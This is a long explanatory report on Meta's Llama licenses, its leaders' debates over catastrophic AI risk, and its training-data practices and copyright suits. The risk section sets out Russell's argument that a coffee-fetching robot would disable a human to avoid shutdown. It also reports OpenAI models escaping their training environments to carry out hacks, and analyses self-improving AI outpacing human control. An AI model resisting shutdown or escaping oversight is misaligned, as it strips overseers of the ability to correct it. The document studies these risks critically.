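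By the standards of July 2024, Meta had published the weights of a frontier model, or something very close to one. Few people could run it at home, because at the usual two bytes per weight the files take up 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of the eight chips in one of Meta's own servers. But a company or government could easily afford the hardware.

### What the license forbids

Meta published these models under its own "community license", which is free of charge and lets most people use, change and redistribute Llama, including for profit. Zuckerberg announced Llama 2 as open source. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* quotes EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, which praised the license, Meta's most permissive yet, but objected to calling it open source.

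The licence can be tested against two definitions from the Open Source Initiative. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets out ten conditions for software licences. The fifth forbids discrimination against any person or group, and the sixth forbids restricting use in any field of work. The Initiative added a definition for AI in October 2024.

Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta can refuse for any reason. Users are counted only once for each version, so a company that later grows past the limit keeps its rights to the version it already has. The clause affects a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to have studied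 its competitors and wanted some control over who used the model. The Open Source Initiative accepted that Meta might want this, but found in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the limit breaks the fifth condition of the Open Source Definition. The clause remained in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

Under the use policy, licensees also promise not to use Llama for a long list of purposes, including terrorism, spam, weapons, controlled drugs and running critical infrastructure. This breaks the sixth condition. The Open Source Initiative objects that nobody can predict which uses will turn out to be valuable, though a ban on terrorism may look harmless. The list also covers legitimate work. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms, for instance, that an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's power grid.

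Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies, as the same page confirms, and a violator who loses the license still has the files. The policy therefore deters businesses with lawyers much more than it deters criminals, and it does not reliably prevent serious harm. If it did, that might justify the restrictions, whatever the license should be called.

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses barred people from using the models or their outputs to improve any other language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1. The concession was substantial because the 405-billion-parameter model was well suited to generating training data for smaller ones. In exchange, Meta required anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama". The Open Source Definition lets a license require a new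 name for a modified program, but Meta's rule also covers separate models that contain none of Llama's weights.

**Undisclosed training data.** The Open Source Initiative's AI definition requires the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirement applies when only the weights are described as open source. Llama does not meet it, and Meta disclosed less about the data as it loosened the licence. The first LLaMA paper, which described a model that businesses could not use, listed each data source with its share of the total, including 4.5% from Wikipedia and 2% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The Llama 2 paper mentions only a new mix of publicly available sources, and the Llama 3 paper "a variety of data sources".

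**Users in the EU.** In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the European Union. RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes a spokesperson, Kate McLaughlin, who blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The exclusion began with Llama 3.2 that September. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies rights to the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU and companies based there. A company based elsewhere can still have its European staff work with the models, and can sell the resulting products to Europeans. This plainly discriminates against a group, but the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* overstates the restriction when it says that any person in the EU is banned from using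 the model "without explanation". The ban covers only the multimodal models and exempts people who use finished products, and Meta had given its reason.

### Meta's reply

When the AI definition came out, a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open-source AI, and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models. Meta has a point about data, because people adapt language models every day with only the weights, whereas programmers need source code to change a program. Capacity's *Show Your Training Data* reported endorsements of the definition from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineers, and predicted that it would upset researchers who release their models but not their data.

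The reply doesn't defend the rest of the license. The user limit, the use policy and the EU exclusion fail the ordinary definition of open source software, which was years old when Meta began calling Llama open source. These terms can be judged without deciding what counts as the source of a neural network. The Free Software Foundation, which uses its own criteria, also rejected the Llama 3.1 license. In its FAQ, Meta now answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by referring, accurately, to a "bespoke commercial license".

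The label was worth something to Meta. It won the company goodwill among programmers, and European law treats open-source models more gently.

### Military use

The Llama 2 policy banned military use, warfare and espionage, and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into a chatbot for military intelligence work. Meta said this violated its policy and dismissed the model as outdated.

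Three days later Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Clegg argued that the US would benefit if American open models prevailed over China's. The Reuters report probably affected the timing but is unlikely to be the only reason for the announcement, because Meta already had more than a dozen partner companies to name.

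The episode showed that the ban had done little, since it kept out American contractors, who obey licenses, but did not stop the Chinese researchers. Meta kept the general ban and made an exception for chosen governments and companies. Its FAQ invites government agencies considering a prohibited use to contact it.

### The Muse Glimmer license

Meta abandoned these terms for Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that its superintelligence lab released on August 10, 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), the model's download page, lists the license as Apache 2.0, a standard license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Verdict described it as permissive. It mainly requires people who pass the model on to include the license, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. It doesn't limit how many users a company can have, bans no purpose or region, and lets people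 train and name other models as they like. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), Willison called the license a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old".

The press disagreed about whether to call the release open source or open weight. SiliconANGLE used the first term in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), and Nolan (2026) used the second in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, gave the most exact description, which Saini (2026) quotes in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*. She said the license is truly open source but the model isn't fully so, because Meta withheld the training data and code.

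Muse Glimmer thus meets the software definition's conditions for a license but not the definition for AI. Publishing a list of data sources would not easily fix that, because Meta trained the model partly on the outputs of its flagship, Muse Spark, whose weights nobody outside the company has. Meta had let people download its most capable model in 2024, though under restrictive terms, whereas in 2026 it released a small model under generous terms and kept the flagship to itself.

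## What Meta's leaders have argued about catastrophic AI risk, 2023–2026

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so publishing them is easiest to defend if catastrophe is unlikely. Until he left Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun argued more often than anyone else at the company that catastrophe was unlikely. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks, had both come to the opposite view in 2023. Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger.

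His case has four premises, and some hold up much better than others.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the first premise in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article in *Scientific American*. They argued that people want to survive and to rule others because humans evolved as a social species. In their view, intelligence is separate from those drives, and a machine that never evolved has no reason to acquire them along with it. LeCun often adds that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and don't try to dominate one another, and that the smartest people rarely run countries.

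Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that the danger doesn't require such drives. In a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell argued that the robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

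The calculation is short. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let $p$ be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect $1-p$. If it presses the button, it gets 1, which is better however small $p$ is. Now suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $c$ for disabling the human. Pressing is then worth $1-c$, and the robot presses only if

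$$1 - c > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, if } c < p.$$

LeCun replied, in effect, that any competent designer would make $c$ large. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that designers could add new safeguards as they discovered bad behavior. He also noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived.

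The penalty deals with the coffee robot, but proposing it concedes Russell's point, because the robot's safety now depends on the penalty and not on whether it wishes to dominate. Designers would need a suitable penalty for every way a machine could gain by getting around people, including ways they haven't thought of. And a machine that expects its designers to change its goals later has the same reason to stop them as the robot had to stop the human. Hinton argues more generally that control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to seek more of it as a means.

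LeCun's longer answer was a design he called objective-driven AI, in which a system plans by searching for actions that meet its goal and satisfy its guardrails. In a passage quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he wrote that such a system must do both "by construction". Bengio would rather avoid the problem by building systems that predict and explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

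LeCun's best argument that future AI will be safe is about a design that Meta's product teams were not building, so even if it works, it has little bearing on what Meta has released. He considers language models such as Llama a dead end and has described them as impossible to control reliably.

### Making AI safe one step at a time

LeCun's second premise is that engineers make technology safe by building it, watching it fail and improving it. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that asking how to make superintelligent AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He says airliners can now cross oceans on two engines because engineers carefully refined the technology for decades, without any special theory of safety.

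Bengio objects that this method works only if people survive the failure and are still in charge. When an engine fails, investigators recover the wreckage and the manufacturer changes the design. A system that could outwit its operators might prevent them from correcting it, leaving no second attempt. Bengio therefore wants strong evidence of safety before anyone builds such a system.

LeCun argued that human-level AI won't arrive suddenly. Long before then, he said, researchers will build a system as capable as a rat or a cat, test it in a confined setting and fix what goes wrong. In May 2024, after the head of OpenAI's superalignment work resigned with a warning, LeCun wrote that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat.

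That reply depends on there being plenty of time, and later events have weakened it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters just before the announcement expected a solution around 2035. LeCun could fairly respond that he meant a different kind of intelligence, such as a cat's understanding of the physical world. But automated AI research depends far more on mathematics and code than on that kind of understanding.

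Failures have also begun outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their training environments and carried out two hacks, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. LeCun's view allows for incidents like these, which people noticed and survived, but it gives no reason to expect that people will notice and survive every later failure.

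### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun's third premise is that if someone builds a dangerous system anyway, better-behaved systems will defeat it. In the 2019 thread he claimed that a machine designed only to neutralize a rogue superintelligence would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Russell called this proposal "frankly terrifying". In a 2024 interview with *Time*, LeCun compared the defending systems to police and armies.

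Bengio objects that attackers often have the easier job. Someone who releases a new virus needs to succeed only once, while the defenders must detect it, develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. AI can speed up vaccine design much more than the other steps. LeCun replied that instructions are the smaller part of making a biological weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

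The reply was reasonable for the models of 2024, which added little to what a search engine could find. It weakens as models become able to guide a novice through the practical work. LeCun's premise suits computer security better, because a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw, then send the fix to millions of machines overnight. Even there, the owners have to install the fix, and the defending AI has to be trustworthy, which is the point in dispute.

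### Who gains from fear

In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture regulation. He wrote to the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, he argued, a handful of companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

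Hinton answered a similar charge from the computer scientist Andrew Ng by pointing to his departure from Google. LeCun responded that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping the lobbyists. This is a better argument than an accusation of bad faith, but a belief can help lobbyists and still be true. LeCun's employer also stood to gain if governments did not restrict open models.

The premise is most useful as a warning against rules that only a few rich companies can meet, because such rules would concentrate power. Bengio agrees that this is dangerous and has proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories under public oversight, so that protecting against rogue AI does not require leaving the technology in private hands.

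### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio argued in person at the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

LeCun relied largely on his first two premises, while Mitchell argued that the extinction scenarios were speculation without evidence, that people had exaggerated AI's powers before, and that the subject distracted from harms already happening. Bengio and Tegmark did not need to show that extinction was likely, because a modest chance of it can reasonably count as a threat. The two sides never settled how large that chance would have to be.

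The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterward. The Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion. A three-point shift in one audience is very little evidence about the strength of the arguments.

Later that year, Hinton wrote that LeCun could consider the risk minuscule only by giving great weight to his own opinion and almost none to those of equally qualified experts. That is a good reason for a company not to base its plans on LeCun's certainty, though it doesn't show who is right.

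### Zuckerberg, from "irresponsible" to the balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg's first well-known statement on catastrophic AI risk came in July 2017, eight days after Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization. In a live video Q&A, Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

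By 2024 Mark Zuckerberg treated catastrophic risk as a concern worth addressing. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. In an open letter that July, he included "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" among the unintended harms of AI and argued that open models were safer because many people could examine them. A year later, announcing his plan for personal superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

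He gave his fullest account on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, he warns of superintelligence controlled by a few people, companies or governments, or by "AI itself". He sees all four as the same problem of unbalanced power. He calls the usual idea of alignment, in which developers perfect one benevolent system, "fundamentally flawed". He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single system could be benevolent to all of them.

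His alternative is personal superintelligence, in the form of agents that stay within legal and safety limits. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unjustly, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. The agents would compete with and check one another, as people and firms do. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

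This argument is stronger than his 2017 remarks. A lab with a secret superintelligence would be hard for anyone to restrain, and many people who otherwise disagree with Zuckerberg share that fear. But he applies an argument about rivalry between people to the problem of controlling the machines. Two lawyers check each other because each is loyal to a different client. If the agents share a hidden flaw, for example because billions of them run on one company's model, having many of them provides no check. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this when he says that several labs with different values would make the balance stronger.

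He also argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so wide adoption would mean that alignment to individuals had been solved. Adoption shows that people find a product useful and have not noticed it acting against their interests. An agent could pass that test for years and still fail in a new situation or once it became more capable.

Zuckerberg calls for humility about biological weapons because there are few precedents. He wants tighter control of physical materials and proposes to adjust if harmful examples begin to appear. This is the same method LeCun describes for aircraft engines, but with biological weapons the first failure could be the worst.

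### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's theory. He writes that a lab that doesn't let AI improve itself will fall behind. But a system that learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power could overtake everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to devote what they need to self-improvement to stay competitive and still commit the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

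His own figure shows how much this leaves open. Let $f$ be the share of computing power that goes to the self-improving system, and let that system be $k$ times as efficient as the rest. People then direct this share of the total effective intelligence:

$$\frac{1-f}{(1-f) + kf}$$

If the self-improving system has 10% of the computers and $k = 100$, people are left with about 8% of the intelligence, even though they have 90% of the computers. To keep a majority, they would have to limit the system to less than 1% of the computers.

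Labs could restore the balance by installing each improvement on the computers that serve the public. The speed of installation would then matter more than the split in computing power, and everybody's agent would come from a system that had redesigned itself. Zuckerberg writes that such a system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and that this is not inherently harmful while the balance of power favors people. He wants labs to watch the system carefully and to "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behavior.

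Five weeks later, Zuckerberg declined to take part in the joint slowdown of advanced AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed for companies and countries. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expressed support for the proposal. Zuckerberg said that every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to go at a safe pace by itself, according to the Associated Press report *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), carried by ABC News. He said that companies face "significant liability" for harm, and that people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same.

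The delay is evidence that Meta will give up some time for safety when a product's users are at risk. Market pressure works best in such cases because customers can leave. It works poorly for a model that a lab uses only internally, or for harm to people who never bought the product. Relying on it also fits badly with Zuckerberg's own account of self-improvement, in which a lab that holds back alone loses, which is the usual reason for wanting an agreement. Some of his employees appear to want one. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, described a statement in which about 1,337 lab employees, including senior people from Meta, asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

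### Wang and the deterrence of superintelligence

Alexandr Wang had written about catastrophic AI risk before he joined Meta. In March 2025, while running the data company Scale AI, he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the possibility that AI systems will do AI research and improve very quickly. A country that tried this and kept control could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control could endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to stop the project either way. They could hack it, corrupt its training or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want states to stabilize it by giving clear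 warnings and building data centers far from cities. They also want states to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, much as states guard the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and to build up their own economic and military strength in AI.

Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and the target of sabotage doesn't retaliate. Software projects are harder to detect than missile silos. Wang's move to Meta in June 2025 was odd given this strategy, because he had proposed guarding the most dangerous weights and was going to work for Mark Zuckerberg, the executive most associated with releasing weights openly.

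### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Wang returned to the subject on November 22, 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His post on X, titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), was the most serious warning yet from anyone in charge of Meta's AI. He wrote that the models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still held them back.

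He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He thought a good future was possible, but Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, quotes him as saying that it probably requires the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

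The first of these doubts is compatible with Zuckerberg's essay, since he wants self-improvement within limits. The second conflicts with it, because if people cannot control something a thousand times more capable than they are, giving one to each of them doesn't obviously help. Wang also asked the whole industry to change, two months after Zuckerberg had argued that each company should look after itself.

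The widely quoted passages do not commit Meta to anything. They contain no limit on self-improvement, no level of ability at which Meta would stop, and no offer to join Amodei's slowdown.

Readers noticed the contrast between the warning and its writer's job. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that the post had more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness and urged elected officials to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings people needed. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

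In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized everyone who had recently come out against a handover, without singling out Wang. He argued that strong pressures would push society toward a handover once superintelligence existed, and that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He also argued that a developer with no good plan even for a well-behaved superintelligence should not be building one.

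Wang answered Favreau the same day. He said that the path was not inevitable, that Meta was investing more in safety "every day", and that he was proud of the work he and Zuckerberg had done. He cited as evidence the delay of Muse and Zuckerberg's call for labs to devote most of their computing power to customers. The next day's reports in Newsweek and Fortune included no response from Zuckerberg.

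Both of Wang's examples came before the post, so they cannot show that Meta changed course because of it. Meanwhile, Lichtenberg reported that Meta had raised the lower end of its forecast for 2026 capital spending at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. Building more data centers is consistent with Zuckerberg's promise to serve billions of users, but the same data centers can run AI that improves itself. Outsiders will be able to check his promise only if Meta discloses how it divides its computing capacity between the two uses.

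## How Meta got its training data, and the lawsuits over it

Meta collected training data from the open web, its own users, paid suppliers and pirate libraries, and in 2026 it began recording its employees' screens.

### The web, Meta's users and paid suppliers

About two-thirds of the training data for the first two generations of Llama came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave that figure in his 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The rest came from sites such as Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub, and from two book collections, Project Gutenberg and the pirated Books3. In 2024 Meta began running its own crawler to gather web pages for AI training.

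Meta also trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos. It said in 2023 that it left out private messages and posts that people had shared only with friends and family. At an Australian Senate hearing in 2024, a Meta privacy executive admitted that the company had collected everything Australian adults had left public since 2007. Few people who posted publicly in 2010 can have expected their posts to be used to train AI. European objections delayed training on public posts in the EU until 2025. Meta also trains on people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant, and it now uses them to target advertising.

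Meta paid people to write and compare the answers used to tune Llama 2, and it bought labeled data from contractors such as Scale AI, in which it later took a large stake. It licensed news from Reuters in 2024 and from publishers including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and Le Monde in 2025, so that its assistant could answer questions about current events. The terms are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether these licenses also allow training. Meta accidentally gave its opponents in court an unredacted copy of its Fox license, and a judge ordered them to destroy it.

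### Recording employees at work

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens under a program called the Model Capability Initiative. It wanted to build agents that could operate a computer, and said its models needed real examples of people using one. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told an employee that nobody could opt out on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). That month Meta also announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

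More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the program. By early June Meta was letting people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month it paused the whole program because the recordings had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project*. Meta had promised to use the data only for training, but this didn't prevent colleagues from seeing it. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the program as suspended. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings.

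### The decision to use LibGen

Books are unusually good training data because they are well written and stay coherent over hundreds of pages. Chhabria quoted a Meta employee who wrote in a message that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP".

Meta first tried to pay for training data, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses. But the rights to license books for AI training often belonged to individual authors rather than publishers. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price.

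In October 2022, Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a "shadow library" that offers books and papers for free whether or not they are under copyright. Meta planned to test whether such books improved Llama and, if they did, to license them or similar works. In spring 2023, still without licenses, it decided to train on the LibGen copies after staff escalated the question to Mark Zuckerberg. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of what certain publishers could have licensed to it, and abandoned the licensing talks. This sequence is damaging to Meta because it suggests that the company used free copies instead of licenses it had been willing to buy.

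The court also released internal messages. One engineer wrote in April 2023 that torrenting from a corporate laptop "doesn't feel right". According to a memo, the GenAI organization had been approved to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ". The conditions included removing files clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing the use of LibGen. The memo did not name the person who gave the approval. Zuckerberg said in his deposition that he hadn't really heard of LibGen.

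In August 2026, three years after the authors sued, Meta's witness on torrenting, James Beldock, testified that FAIR's leadership had approved LibGen but that Meta did not know which individuals were responsible. PayAuthors, a service that tracks these cases for authors, summarizes the testimony in *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026). Beldock also said that lawyers took part in dataset reviews, so responsibility for using LibGen extended beyond a few careless engineers. By January 2025, Meta's internal catalog listed Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries, as approved for Llama 4.

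In October 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who approved the downloads at issue, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). He also told Meta to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted around July 13, 2023, about a week after the authors filed their suit. The timing looks bad but does not establish why Meta deleted the files.

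### Why Meta won on fair use

By the time of the June 25, 2025 ruling, the plaintiffs were the writer Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors. Meta did not dispute that it had copied their books but relied on fair use as its defense. Fair use lets people copy protected works without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research, depending on how judges weigh four factors.

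| Factor | What the judge asks | Favored | Chhabria's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Is the new use different from the original's, and is it commercial? | Meta | People read books for entertainment or education, but use Llama to edit, translate and write code |
| Nature of the work | Is the work creative? | Authors | Novels, plays and memoirs are highly expressive, and Llama learned from that expression |
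| Amount copied | Did the copier take more than the purpose required? | Meta | Whole books train a model better than parts of books |
| Effect on the market | Would such copying, if widespread, replace sales of the original? | Meta | The authors offered no real evidence of lost sales |

Chhabria treated the fourth factor as the most important. The authors first argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed for the purpose. The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees. Chhabria considered this circular, because everyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee. If that counted as harm, the fourth factor would favor the copyright owner in every case.

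He thought a third argument, market dilution, could often succeed. A model trained on books can help people produce a flood of competing books in a fraction of the time. A machine-written romance can take a sale from a human-written one even if it copies no sentences. Famous authors might lose little, but these books could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

Meta and a group of law professors replied that only outputs that infringe copyright should count as harm. Judge William Alsup had taken a similar view two days earlier in a case against Anthropic, comparing the effect to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called this comparison "inapt" because no child can write countless books. Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Use and AI Training*, note that both judges considered training highly transformative, meaning that it gave the books a new purpose.

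His distinction is sound as a matter of economics, but dilution is hard to prove. Authors would need evidence that

- Llama can write such books
- those books compete with the authors' own
- the competition costs the authors a substantial number of sales
- training on copyrighted books makes Llama a significantly stronger competitor than it would otherwise be.

The last is probably the hardest, since a model trained only on older, uncopyrighted books might also flood the market. The authors barely raised the issue, while Meta's expert found that Llama 3's release had no visible effect on their sales. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments". He did not need his views on dilution to decide the case, and they do not bind other judges.

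Chhabria also rejected Meta's claim that making developers pay would stop the technology. Meta had estimated that generative AI would bring in $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Chhabria wrote that companies expecting that much revenue would find a way to license books.

Anthropic, which had also downloaded pirate libraries, agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, after Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use but keeping a library of pirated books was not. Meta has continued to fight its case and has no such ruling against it, because Judge Chhabria treated its downloads as part of the training.

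### Whether Meta shared the books

The ruling did not decide whether Meta had illegally distributed books while downloading them. Meta used BitTorrent, software that assembles a file from pieces on many users' computers. By default, it also uploads pieces to other users, both during the download (called "leeching" in the case) and afterward ("seeding"). A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding but apparently not leeching.

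Meta says that even if it uploaded something, it may not have uploaded these authors' books. That depends on how much it uploaded. It had downloaded at least 666 copies of their works, by various routes. Suppose 300 of them came by torrent, and that Meta uploaded pieces of 1% of its files, chosen at random. The chance that it missed all 300 is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If Meta uploaded pieces of only 0.1% of its files, the chance is 74%. File selection in real torrents is not random, but the example shows why the authors want the server records. Beldock said that Meta did not know how much it had uploaded, that the engineers did not understand the upload settings, and that Meta had no BitTorrent policy until 2025.

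In 2026 Meta added a broader defense. It argued that any uploading was part of a fair use, because sharing is inherent in BitTorrent and Anna's Archive offered no other way to download its collection in bulk. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that publishers tried to test this argument by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic had configured their BitTorrent software. Hixson refused the request, reasoning that experts could examine a BitTorrent program instead, but in September 2026 he ordered Meta to hand over the commands its staff had typed on the servers used for torrenting.

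The necessity argument looks weak, since the script shows that Meta could change some of the program's behavior. Meta's stronger argument may be that the uploading, like the downloading, was for training. But the strangers who received the pieces were presumably not all training language models.

The authors now also accuse Meta of contributory infringement, meaning it helped other people copy. The Supreme Court recently ruled for the internet provider Cox in a suit over its customers' piracy, but MLex pointed out that the decision may not help Meta much, because the authors object to Meta's own use of BitTorrent.

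No judge had decided the torrent question by the end of October 2026. A schedule set in March makes the authors' main brief due on December 11, 2026, and Chhabria will hear arguments on February 25, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. The authors also want to appeal the fair use ruling, but according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria made them wait so that the appeals court could consider it with related cases.

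### Later suits over books and art

Meta had asked the court to rule on the thirteen authors' claims before considering a class action. Its victory therefore bound only those authors, and others could still sue with better evidence.

The first trial will be in a case brought by Entrepreneur Media, a magazine and book publisher. Chhabria set it for May 3, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). He is also handling suits by Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella, and Cambronne, the journalist John Carreyrou's company. Meta again argues in these cases that its training was fair use and that any uploading was part of it.

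Five large publishers, Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill, and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and Zuckerberg personally. The case moved from New York to California in September 2026. A month later the plaintiffs asked for Chhabria to hear it, and Meta agreed that it was related to *Kadrey*, as PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026) reported. Publishers can gather sales figures across many titles more easily than the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* could, so this case may properly test the market dilution argument. Textbook authors filed a separate proposed class action in July.

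On October 19, 2026, another 231 authors filed four nearly identical suits, and 61 more authors and authors' companies filed a fifth. They avoided a class action because they fear it would settle their claims cheaply. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, fifty times what Anthropic agreed to pay per book. Chhabria has taken over at least two of the five suits.

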